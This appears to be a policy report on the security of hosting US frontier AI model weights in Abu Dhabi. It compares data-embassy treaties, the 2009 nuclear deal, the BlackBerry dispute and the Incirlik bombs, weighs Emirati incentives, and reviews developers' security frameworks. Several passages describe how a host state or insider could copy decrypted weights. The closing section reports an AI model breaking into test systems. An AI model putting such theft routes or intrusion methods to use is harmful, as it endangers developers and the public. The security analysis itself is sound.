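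Estonia runs its government largely on digital records. After cyberattacks in 2007, it considered keeping copies in its ordinary embassies, but these lacked the equipment, according to Mondaq's *Data Embassies*. In June 2017 it signed an agreement to keep them in Luxembourg instead. e-Estonia (2020), which promotes the country's digital government, lists ten datasets chosen for backup, including the population, land and business registers. If Estonia lost its own data centres in an attack, it could use the copies to keep governing.

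It was unclear whether the Vienna Convention would protect servers. Laura Kask, an Estonian legal adviser, says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first to test this in court. Estonia and Luxembourg wrote a separate agreement, whose text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament.

Under the agreement, no Luxembourg official, police officer or soldier may enter the premises without Estonia's approval. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and the data count as Estonian state archives, which no court can order anyone to search or seize. Estonia may use any encryption it likes. Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own, which its government took to mean NATO's standards of physical security. Three arbitrators settle disputes, and if either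 side stalls, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint them. Either government can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, but Luxembourg may then hand the data only to a representative of Estonia.

Two terms of Estonia's data embassy agreement with Luxembourg would be a problem in Abu Dhabi. Luxembourg may presume Estonia's consent to enter during a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action, and a Gulf site within range of Iranian missiles could often have such emergencies. The agreement also gives people no immunity, so Luxembourg's police could arrest an engineer who worked in the server room even though they could not search it.

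Luxembourg's government owns the data centre that holds Estonia's "e-embassy", and an Estonian authority is responsible for security, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. If Luxembourg's intelligence service secretly copied a disk, Estonia might never notice and could not get the information back. No such breach is publicly known, but Luxembourg has little reason to want Estonia's land register, and both countries belong to the European Union and NATO. Luxembourg also gains from its reputation as a safe place for other states' data. Monaco opened a similar e-embassy there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

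### Would a Gulf data embassy cover an American cluster?

Saudi Arabia has gone furthest towards offering such protection to private companies. Its finance minister told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on a legal framework for data embassies, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The government published the draft Global AI Hub Law three months later. It describes three kinds of hub, each of which could be a whole data centre or a separate part of one. The table draws on two law firms, Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025).

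| Type of hub | What it would host | What it would need | Immunity | Use for an American cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government's own data and services | A treaty with that government | For staff, premises, communications, data and technology, as the treaty provides | Only if the US government were the user |
| Extended | A foreign operator's services, under foreign law | A treaty, with the foreign government vouching for the operator | Unclear | The closest fit for a company such as Microsoft |
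| Virtual | Customers' content on a Saudi-registered provider's servers | Saudi approval of the provider | None | Perhaps a developer's weights, if they count as a customer's content |

The draft also lets the Saudi Council of Ministers end any arrangement for reasons of national security, or if the kingdom breaks off relations with the other country. The law would then keep protecting the hub for at least 120 days so that its users could move out. An operator could erase model weights in minutes, so the length of this period would matter less than whether the security services respected it. At a virtual hub, the authorities could also act against content they reasonably considered harmful to the kingdom.

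Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the law. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* still called it a draft, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as unenacted. When the draft came out, analysts expected it to help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips, according to Computer Weekly. Washington approved chips for Humain in November 2025 anyway, which may have given the Saudi government less reason to hurry.

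In 2018 Bahrain passed a law that lets a foreign country apply its own law to customers' data in designated cloud services. The World Economic Forum gives the example of data that remain under Swiss law. Bahrain's promises did not bind Iran, however, and Iranian drones have left Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain offline since April 2026.

The UAE does not appear to have a comparable law, although Emirati officials and companies promote the idea. In January 2026 G42 launched its Digital Embassies framework, in which a foreign country's law would continue to govern its data on G42's infrastructure under agreements between governments. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, endorsed the plan. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes the framework as part of G42's effort to win foreign governments as customers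 for its data centres.

G42's plan would be a poor way to protect American weights, because its subsidiary Core42 would run the technical side, including the controls over who may log in and what they may see. A foreign ministry might accept that, but a developer worried about the Emirati state would be handing its access controls to a company chaired by the state's national security adviser. The agreement between governments is the part worth copying. The UAE already accepts in principle that another country's law can apply to computers on its soil, so Washington could ask for the same promise for clusters that American companies control themselves.

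Gulf customers increasingly use "digital embassy" for a different arrangement, in which a service can be moved from Abu Dhabi to another country and stay under Emirati control. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that the threat of strikes had led customers to ask about digital embassies. Emirati services would then be hosted abroad, so the UAE would have its own reasons to want host countries to honour such agreements.

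A US-UAE treaty modelled on Luxembourg's would need special wording to treat OpenAI's weights as American state archives, because they belong to a company. It would also need added provisions to protect the engineers, limit emergency entry, and specify who investigates a suspected theft. Luxembourg hosts one small data centre for Estonia, whereas Abu Dhabi would be giving up part of its authority over the computers that its own ministries and hospitals depend on. The World Economic Forum's warning that "[w]eak observability can defeat strong paper protections" applies equally to Abu Dhabi.

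### The nuclear agreement of 2009

The UAE Embassy offers several older arrangements as proof that the UAE can look after American technology. GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with Emirati backing, has made classified chips for the American military for more than 15 years. The plants that make them are in New York and Vermont, so American police and courts protect those secrets. The embassy also mentions Abu Dhabi's airport, where American border officers inspect passengers bound for the United States and enforce American law. The UAE lets these officers work on its soil, but their main sanction is to refuse someone entry to the United States, which they could also do in New York.

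Nuclear power is a more serious precedent, because the UAE holds the reactors and fuel it promised not to misuse. American law requires an agreement with safeguards, known as a 123 agreement, before companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel. The UAE signed one in May 2009 and promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. It also wrote the ban into Emirati law. Both processes can produce material for bombs. The country now has four South Korean-built reactors at Barakah, which supply about a quarter of its electricity and run on imported fuel.

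Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check that the fuel stays where it should. They can do this because reactor fuel comes in large metal assemblies that each have a serial number and weigh more than half a tonne. Used assemblies are so radioactive that workers can move them only under heavy shielding. Inspectors count the assemblies, seal containers and review camera footage. The agency aims to detect a diversion of used fuel within three months, since a state would need about one to three months to turn it into material for a bomb. A state without a reprocessing plant, such as the UAE, would first have to build one, which would take much longer and be hard to hide.

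If the UAE broke the ban or its inspection agreement, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of the material and equipment it had supplied. Washington has never had to do this to the UAE. India's case shows the limits of such remedies. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that inspectors had no right to monitor. The United States later stopped supplying fuel to another Indian plant, at Tarapur, but the used American fuel stayed in India. A right of return works only if the host cooperates or fears the consequences of refusing.

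The UAE gained reactors, electricity and a reputation as a responsible buyer. It lost little by giving up enrichment, because it could buy fuel on the world market. The deal also lets the UAE seek to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms, so the ban depends partly on American talks with Saudi Arabia.

A similar agreement would suit chips, because inspectors can count them and a supplier can ask for them back. For model weights, it would lack the most important safeguard, which is that stolen material is of little immediate use. The UAE has no plant that could turn used nuclear fuel into a weapon, but running a stolen model takes only chips, which the Emirati state can already buy.

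### The BlackBerry dispute of 2010

The UAE has also directly pressured a foreign technology company. Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones, routed customers' encrypted messages through servers abroad. On 1 August 2010 the Emirati telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October, saying that the services let people act without legal accountability. About 500,000 people in the UAE used them. Yousef Al Otaiba, already the ambassador in Washington, replied to American criticism that his country wanted only the cooperation that RIM gave the United States and other governments.

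Three days before the deadline, the regulator said the services now complied with Emirati rules and would continue. Neither side explained what had changed. RIM had insisted it had no master key to its corporate customers' email, because each customer created its own key. Its consumer messages had weaker protection. When India made similar demands, RIM eventually gave Indian authorities access to consumer messages but said it could not open corporate email. RIM may have made the same concession in the UAE, or the regulator may have been unwilling to cut off half a million phones.

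Emirati customers already had one reason for suspicion. In 2009 Etisalat, the state-controlled phone company, sent BlackBerry users an update that it said would improve network performance. People noticed their batteries running down, and security researchers found that the program could forward copies of their emails. RIM said it had not authorised the update and published a tool to remove it. Etisalat, now called e&, has held a stake in Khazna. Nobody has shown that the state ordered the update. Its ability to copy emails was discovered because a flaw in the program drained batteries, not through an audit.

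RIM kept its main servers outside the UAE, but the state could still pressure it by threatening its market there. An American AI company could face the same threat without keeping any weights in Abu Dhabi. But the regulator wanted messages sent by people on Emirati territory, which most governments claim a right to intercept, and a demand for OpenAI's weights would be much harder to defend in public. RIM could also hand over some messages and keep its business, whereas a developer that handed over its weights would be giving away its main product. The secrecy is a closer parallel. If a company and an Emirati agency quietly settled a dispute over access to a server hall, outsiders might learn as little about it as BlackBerry's customers learned about RIM's settlement.

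### American bombs at a Turkish air base

The United States keeps nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey. Neither government confirms this, but outside researchers estimated that there were about fifty in 2016. The base belongs to Turkey, but American airmen guard the bombs, which sit in vaults beneath the floors of aircraft shelters. Each bomb has a lock that opens only with a code under American control, and entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon. A NATO treaty on visiting forces generally lets the United States, rather than Turkey, prosecute American personnel for what they do on duty.

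This arrangement is close to the "vault within a vault" that Microsoft's president described for model weights, plus soldiers and legal protection for the people inside. The arrangement came under strain on the night of 15 July 2016, when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' jets. The government closed the airspace and cut off the base's mains electricity, and the Americans relied on generators for almost a week. Turkish police arrested the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of taking part in the coup.

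Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs, so the coup attempt did not test the locks or the guards. But it showed that a host can cut off power and movement within hours for reasons unrelated to its guest, and that a government's promise may not bind its own officers. The United States had relied on the Turkish state for the base's outer security, and the base's commander was allegedly part of the plot.

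Turkey has also used American sites as leverage. Congress stopped arms sales to Turkey after its 1974 invasion of Cyprus. In 1975 Turkey responded by suspending American operations at military installations on its soil, apart from NATO tasks, and placing the sites under Turkish control. The sites reopened in 1978, after Congress lifted the embargo. Washington's main threat against the UAE is to withhold chips, and the Turkish case suggests that a host might respond by taking control of the data centres.

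Turkey gained American protection and a role in NATO's nuclear planning, which gave it good reason not to interfere with the bombs. The arrangement also constrained the United States. When relations soured in 2019, American officials reviewed plans to remove the weapons, and one told The New York Times that they were essentially Erdoğan's hostages, because flying them out would in effect have ended the alliance.

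### Where the comparison with weights fails

The four cases compare with model weights as follows.

| Case | What the arrangement protected | Who had custody | Could the owner detect a breach? | Could anyone reverse it? | What the host gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian data in Luxembourg | Copies of state records | Luxembourg's government, with Estonia in charge of security | Forced entry, yes; secret copying, perhaps not | No | Rent, and a name as a safe host |
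| US-UAE nuclear agreement | Fuel and equipment that could help make a bomb | The UAE, under IAEA inspection | Very probably | Mostly, if the UAE returned the material | Reactors, electricity and trust |
| BlackBerry in the UAE | Private messages | RIM abroad, and Emirati phone companies along the way | Outsiders could not | No | Possibly access to messages |
| American bombs at Incirlik | Nuclear weapons | American airmen, on a Turkish base | Almost certainly | Possibly, by recovering or disabling a bomb | Protection and a say in NATO |
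| Frontier weights in Abu Dhabi | A file worth billions of dollars | Microsoft at its own sites; planned to be OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Perhaps not | No | Local access to advanced AI |

The nuclear arrangements depend on being able to count the bombs. If someone took one of fifty, the guards would find an empty vault, and the United States could demand the bomb back. Model weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves nothing missing, and a thief who returned one copy could keep another. The United States faced the same problem with an ally in the 1980s, when Jonathan Pollard, an American naval analyst, passed large numbers of secret documents to Israel. The alliance survived, and Israel later returned some of the documents, but its officials had already read them.

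An operator also has to keep a model's weights decrypted for as long as a server is running inference. The bombs at Incirlik, by contrast, can stay locked in their vaults for decades, and Estonia can leave its backup encrypted until it needs it.

The two cases also differ in scale and ownership. American airmen at Incirlik may use force to defend the bombs, and a Turkish attack on them would be an attack on the United States. Private guards in Abu Dhabi would have no such standing against Emirati police. Secretly copying a company's file would look more like ordinary espionage than an attack, and governments often protest espionage and then forgive it.

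An owner can get rid of model weights without moving them, which is an advantage over nuclear bombs. Turkey closed the airspace over Incirlik in July 2016, so the United States could not have flown its bombs out without defying its host. An operator in Abu Dhabi could destroy its encryption keys on site and leave no usable weights to seize, unless somebody had already copied the keys or the unencrypted weights.

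## Does the UAE have reason to keep its promises?

The UAE has much more to gain from American technology than Luxembourg does from storing Estonia's records, but a frontier model's weights are also far more tempting than a land register.

### What the UAE would lose

The UAE cannot build its AI industry without American chips. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that the American lead in technology was the main reason they were willing to break with China in AI. Chinese companies make good models, but American export controls keep them from making enough advanced chips to fill a 5 GW campus. The officials' reasoning implies that the UAE's loyalty could weaken if China caught up. The UAE had earlier turned to Chinese firms for its 5G networks.

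Software may also tie the country to American suppliers. A Microsoft executive told the researchers that customers who build on its cloud soon find it too difficult to return to Huawei. CSIS was sceptical, because a company with G42's money and engineers could probably manage the move. G42 says it wants to "abstract the silicon away", so that customers don't notice whose chips they are using. But its other known suppliers, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are also American and subject to the same export controls.

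The UAE has become more dependent on the United States militarily since the war with Iran began. In April 2026 Washington gave notice of a $644 million sale of bombs and guidance equipment to the UAE, according to PRIA (2026), a site that summarises federal notices. The export rule of July 2026 also lets Emirati government agencies receive some American military goods without individual licences. If Washington reversed the rule because model weights were stolen, the Emirati armed forces would also lose this exemption.

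The UAE Embassy says the country has committed $1.4 trillion to its partnership with the United States, more than twice its annual economic output. "We are not hedging," its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said. The money the UAE has already invested in America gives it a reason to keep its promises, because the US government can freeze foreign assets, as it did with Russia's in 2022. Money that the UAE has promised but not yet spent gives Abu Dhabi leverage instead, because it can slow or stop the payments.

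G42's removal of Chinese hardware is harder to value. G42 put it at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, but The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the company had removed about $150 million of Huawei equipment, according to *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, from the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva. Both figures could be true, because the larger one covers all the Chinese hardware and may reflect what G42 originally paid. Even so, G42 may have given up much less than its own figure suggests.

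The same story describes how G42 came to comply. In 2023 the White House asked the CIA to find out whether the company was really breaking with China. The agency's station chief in Abu Dhabi collected intelligence on G42 and explained to its managers what Washington wanted. When he learned of something that contradicted the promises of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, he told Xiao or the Emirati authorities unofficially, and the problem soon disappeared. Some American officials thought he had become too close to the Emirati leadership and was helping Washington overlook G42's remaining Chinese ties, according to NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli news site. The Jerusalem Post reports that his work helped ease suspicion of the company.

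Supporters of the Gulf projects can fairly cite G42's fixes as evidence that American pressure works. But G42 made them after American intelligence had found the problems, and an agency that can detect a Huawei server might never learn that someone copied a file.

### How far the break with China goes

Emirati officials promised CSIS less than the phrase "we are not hedging" suggests. One said that decoupling from China was necessary in "that isolated part of our economy" that uses sensitive American technology. Another called a complete break with China "anathema". China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and their non-oil trade reached $82 billion in 2023, a third more than in 2021. The United States also trades heavily with China, so the UAE's trade with China matters less than whether the UAE can keep it separate from AI.

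Some of the separation from China exists mainly on paper. G42 reportedly transferred its Chinese shares to Lunate, which gave it a cleaner record with Washington, but Sheikh Tahnoon, who oversees both companies, kept an interest in the same Chinese firms. Other Emirati companies have not made even this change. In 2022 the telecoms company e& launched a platform with Huawei for running computing tasks close to mobile users, months after it launched a similar one with Microsoft. In 2024 it agreed to keep working with Huawei.

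Military links are a more serious sign of hedging. In July 2024 the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang, in western China. CSIS says the exercise may have given China's military information about Western combat aircraft. The United States named the UAE a "major defense partner" only a few months later.

American intelligence also concluded in about 2020 that Chinese military personnel were staying at Zayed Military City, a base in Abu Dhabi, according to Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*. One of its two sources, both former senior US officials, said that Americans had asked to enter part of the base and the UAE had refused. Neither would say how the United States knew who was inside, and the Emirati and Chinese embassies did not comment. According to the same article, the UAE halted work on a suspected Chinese military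 port near Abu Dhabi in 2021 at Washington's request, but leaked American documents suggested that the work had resumed a year later. If these accounts are right, the UAE has refused an American request for access and quietly reversed a concession.

The most direct allegation against G42 came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and that China's military had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The technology included software that optimises a missile's flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The sources did not know whether G42 realised how China would use it, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile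 tech* (2025).

The story changed as others repeated it. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff, says that G42 passed on American technology, whereas Middle East Eye says only that the technology came from G42. If G42 shared its own software, it broke no promise to Washington. The reported transfer also came before G42 broke with Huawei, and none of these accounts describes American AI technology reaching China through G42 since then.

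In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, which he said had "active relationships with blacklisted entities". G42 categorically denied its "supposed connections" to the Chinese government and its military industry, Space War reported.

### The state's record of hacking

The UAE has also spied for its own purposes, which bears more directly on whether it might take model weights for itself. G42 inherited large parts of DarkMatter, a state-linked firm that hired former employees of the US National Security Agency. DarkMatter's surveillance reached American citizens, which led to an FBI investigation. Xiao ran part of DarkMatter before he headed G42. He had also run a messaging app, since withdrawn from Apple's and Google's stores, that American intelligence agencies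 identified as an Emirati spying tool, according to Senate Banking Democrats. The app's makers denied this.

According to Ithildin's *Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan*, an anonymous online dossier, the US Justice Department charged three former contractors on Project Raven, DarkMatter's surveillance operation, under export control law. They avoided trial by settling in 2021 for about $1.7 million in total. Prosecutors pursued the Americans they could reach, but the UAE government, which had hired them, faced no public penalty.

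DarkMatter closed in 2019, before the UAE had a multibillion-dollar chip supply to protect, so the same officials might be more careful today. Xiao told Fortune (2023) that G42 had always handled data carefully. Still, the state has shown that it can recruit skilled hackers and is willing to use them against foreigners.

### Would Washington punish a breach?

American threats worked best before the UAE had the chips. In 2023 a senior Commerce Department official told Sheikh Tahnoon he would have to choose between American and Chinese technology, according to Nasha Niva. Washington was considering blacklisting G42, and the sheikh agreed to an independent audit. The United States had also delayed the sale of F-35 fighters to the UAE over its ties to China, which did some harm to an American manufacturer and to relations with the UAE.

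Washington has been more lenient since. After the missile report, Burnham's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, called for a stronger intelligence review and urged the government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE in the meantime. Twenty-five days after the Financial Times story, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips for G42. American agencies had known of the allegation for three years and may have resolved their concerns about it. But Emirati officials could reasonably conclude that an old accusation, even one involving Chinese missiles, would not stop chip exports.

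The upgrade of July 2026 rewarded the UAE for its help in the war and gave away much of what Washington could offer. Revoking the status would openly insult a country whose bases American forces are using.

EnterpriseAM suggests that the April 2027 deadline on G42's approval might let the United States allow the approval to lapse if technology leaked to China, or give it leverage in talks about the $1.4 trillion investment pledge. The deadline might also reflect the Trump administration's taste for owning shares in important companies. A deadline used to obtain investment or shares would do little for security, because G42 could win its renewal by paying.

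G42's American shareholders would probably lobby against a cut-off. The UAE has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so a developer whose weights had been stolen might have to accuse one of its own investors. The White House also favors the project. At Davos in January 2026, its AI adviser, David Sacks, described the UAE and G42 as a critical partner, according to a G42 press release (2026).

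President Trump's family also has a financial tie to Sheikh Tahnoon through a $500 million investment in its cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. An investment vehicle that the sheikh backed signed the deal for 49 percent of the company four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The Wall Street Journal found that $187 million went upfront to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million to entities of the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy (Jaramillo, 2026, *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*). Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board, and MGX later used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment.

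World Liberty confirmed the sale but said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved. A spokesman called any link to chip policy "100% false", and the White House said there were no conflicts of interest. A shareholder sued in October 2026, arguing that the investment violated the constitutional ban on gifts from foreign states, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

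Senate Banking Democrats list ten administration decisions after the deal that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals. The timing does not prove that the money influenced these decisions. Several have other plausible explanations, and the withdrawal of the diffusion rule also removed chip limits for many countries that had made no such investment. For deterrence, though, Emirati beliefs matter as much as American motives. If Sheikh Tahnoon thinks the investment will protect him from punishment, American threats will have less effect on him, even if he is wrong.

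He also has to think beyond the current president. A theft might come to light years later, under an administration with no such tie and perhaps less need for Emirati bases.

### What a threat is worth

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows how much the threat of losing chips adds to a contractual penalty. Suppose a contract lets a developer claim $1.5 billion, the amount Microsoft invested in G42, for stolen weights through arbitration in London. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that someone detects the theft and can prove it. The expected cost to the thief is 30 percent of $1.5 billion, or $0.45 billion.

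Training the stolen model might have cost $1 billion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2024 that models at about that price were already in training, and newer ones probably cost more. A government that weighed only the training cost against the expected penalty would steal the weights. To make the theft unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed $3.3 billion or the chance of detection would have to exceed two in three.

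The UAE also stands to lose future chips. The May 2025 accord envisaged up to 500,000 a year. According to CSIS, xAI reportedly raised $6 billion in 2024 to buy 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or $60,000 each. At that price, 500,000 chips would cost $30 billion. The UAE would keep this money if deliveries stopped, so its loss would be the profit and influence it expected from the chips. If those are worth a fifth of the price, a cut-off would cost the UAE $6 billion a year, or $30 billion over five years.

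| Chance of detection and proof | Expected cost of a $1.5 billion penalty alone | With a certain five-year cut-off | With a one-in-four chance of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.45 billion | $9.45 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 10% | $0.15 billion | $3.15 billion | $0.9 billion |

If Washington is certain to impose the cut-off, the expected cost of the theft is 21 times as high as the penalty alone, and far higher than the $1 billion gain. If Abu Dhabi expects Washington to act only one time in four, the expected cost still exceeds the gain at a 30 percent chance of detection, but roughly equals it at 10 percent. The existing checks on weights could probably achieve a rate closer to 10 percent.

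Training cost is a poor measure of what the model is worth to the UAE. It overstates the gain to a government that can already rent the same model, and it may greatly understate the gain to one that sees AI as a matter of survival. A foreign official told the CSIS researchers that Sheikh Tahnoon expects AI to be able to do any human job in the near future, with revolutionary effects on the economy and national security. If the model were worth $10 billion to the UAE, stealing it would have a slightly positive expected value even if the chance of detection were 30 percent and detection always led to a cut-off. But rulers rarely decide by expected value, and a government that expects AI to replace its oil income might refuse even a small risk of being cut off.

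### Three ways to lose the weights

The UAE's incentives also depend on who would end up with the copy.

**Taking the weights for itself** would give the UAE a model that it could use in secret, without the developer's safeguards, and that nobody could switch off. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed why a foreign government might want such a model. Punishment is also least certain in this case, because the UAE would be an ally spying on an American company, and Washington has forgiven allies for worse. The UAE would be more tempted if relations worsened and it expected to lose its chips anyway.

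**Passing the weights to China** would make much less sense for the Emirati government. It might earn Beijing's gratitude, but it would give a rival the technology that makes Abu Dhabi valuable as a host. It would also be the breach Washington is most likely to punish, since both parties in Congress have worried about it for years. The deterrent is strong, but only for people who share the government's interests, and an employee or a company with Chinese partners might not. The missile report leaves open whether G42 knew where its software would end up.

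**Chinese spying on the UAE** would not require any decision by the Emirati government. Abu Dhabi would be a victim with every reason to prevent the theft, so the risk depends on its ability to do so. Wildcats and Black Sheep's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, which appears to reproduce a *Wired* profile, says that Huawei's engineers once moved freely through Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technology sites. They may have left with detailed knowledge of the buildings and the people who run them.

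The war has shown that the Emirati authorities can miss a purchase they have very strong reason to stop. According to leaked records reviewed by the Financial Times and described in News Times' *Iran secretly bought Chinese satellite tech via UAE* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards used a company in the UAE to buy Chinese satellite equipment for their missile and drone programme. The Guards later attacked the UAE with missiles and drones.

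Threats against the UAE would not deter Chinese spies, though they would encourage G42 to spend more on security. They could also encourage the company to hide a break-in. If G42 could lose its chips over any leak, a manager who found a Chinese intruder in the network would have a reason to clean up without telling Washington.

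## Which models should be hosted in the Gulf, and on what terms?

Stealing an old model does less harm than stealing the newest, so a developer can limit the danger by choosing which models to host in the Gulf. No American export rule now restricts that choice. The decision rests mainly with the companies whose models are most likely to run in Abu Dhabi, and three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have published rules for securing their most capable systems.

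### What the companies require of themselves

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. It reaches the Critical level when it creates a new kind of danger.

For High models, OpenAI requires strictly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring, regular outside audits and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. For Critical models, it promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

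OpenAI does not say which attackers the High controls should stop, beyond "external and internal adversaries". The controls include data-centre security and require continuous vetting of suppliers, which would presumably cover Oracle and G42. But they set no rule for sites abroad or for a government with power over the building. OpenAI cites, among other standards, the NIST catalogue that G42 also drew on, and the CSIS researchers doubted that G42's controls would stop a state-backed attacker.

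In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, OpenAI commits to encrypting weights on disk and in transit, and to controlling access to the sites that host them and inspecting those sites. The framework makes no exception for foreign sites, but it does not mention protecting weights while a chip is using them, which is when a host state with access to the machines would have its best chance of stealing them. The commitment also covers only "unreleased" weights. If that means weights OpenAI has not published for download, the commitment covers all its commercial models. If it means models OpenAI has not yet launched, the commitment ends just when a model would go to Abu Dhabi.

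Anthropic's safety policy is clearer about partners. It commits the company to stricter safeguards when a model has certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic activated the third level of protection, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly to keep people from stealing the weights, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that month required the company to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 security standard even on a partner's premises, which would include a Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi.

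But the ASL-3 standard leaves out the attackers who matter most in the Gulf. It covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who target many organisations, but not state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. In May 2025 the company also widened its exclusion of insiders, according to the standard's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the change excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. That excludes, for example, an engineer in Abu Dhabi who copies a file because the security service has threatened to deport him.

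Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It now publishes safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One reason it gave was that a single company probably cannot protect model weights from the most capable states without government help. This matches RAND's assessment, but it means Anthropic does not promise to withstand such an attacker on its own.

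Some of Anthropic's earlier plans would suit a Gulf site well. In October 2024 it described sweeping its premises for listening devices, granting access to weights only temporarily, and planting fake weights to catch intruders. It called these descriptions non-binding.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, Microsoft promised to protect models with High-risk abilities from most cybercrime groups and from insiders. It promised its strongest safeguards for models with Critical abilities, but admitted that security practices needed more work before they could protect such models.

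| Company | Security for its most capable models | Partners' sites abroad | Attackers excluded or not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A list of controls at High; a halt to development at Critical until it sets a standard | Suppliers and hosting sites covered in general terms | No mention of state attackers in the list of controls |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | ASL-3 security standard | Must document how a partner's site meets the standard | States that target the company, state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders |
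| Microsoft | Protection from most cybercrime groups and insiders at High; stronger but unfinished safeguards at Critical | No specific rule | States, at the High level |

A site could therefore comply with any of the three sets of rules and still be open to theft by the Emirati government.

### What follows for GPT-6 Astra?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level, and it began the release two days later. By then it had started encrypting stored copies of the model and isolating them more strictly, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

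OpenAI concluded that these safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It has not published a general security standard for Critical models, though its framework made one a condition of further development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already noted that the company had not specified how it would respond to the Critical thresholds. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

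OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards mainly to prevent people from misusing the model and the model from attacking computers without permission. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions special controls against theft of the weights. Most of the other safeguards work only while OpenAI runs the model, so they would not constrain a thief. They include checking who users are, reading the model's reasoning for signs of trouble and closing suspicious accounts.

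The same document shows how much those safeguards restrict Astra. Asked for code that proves a security flaw can be exploited, it completed 2.4 percent of the tasks for ordinary users and 92 percent for vetted defenders with special access. In a laboratory test, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broke into a test version after 29 hours, then into the official version after 12 more. It took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. But the security company Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

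Abu Dhabi's past hacking makes these abilities more worrying. Project Raven relied on former American intelligence staff, whom the Justice Department could later charge. A stolen copy of Astra could do some of that work without contractors who could be prosecuted. A state that held Astra could also use it to search for weaknesses in a data centre's defences before a newer model arrived there, helping it steal that model. In a test with software similar to OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one.

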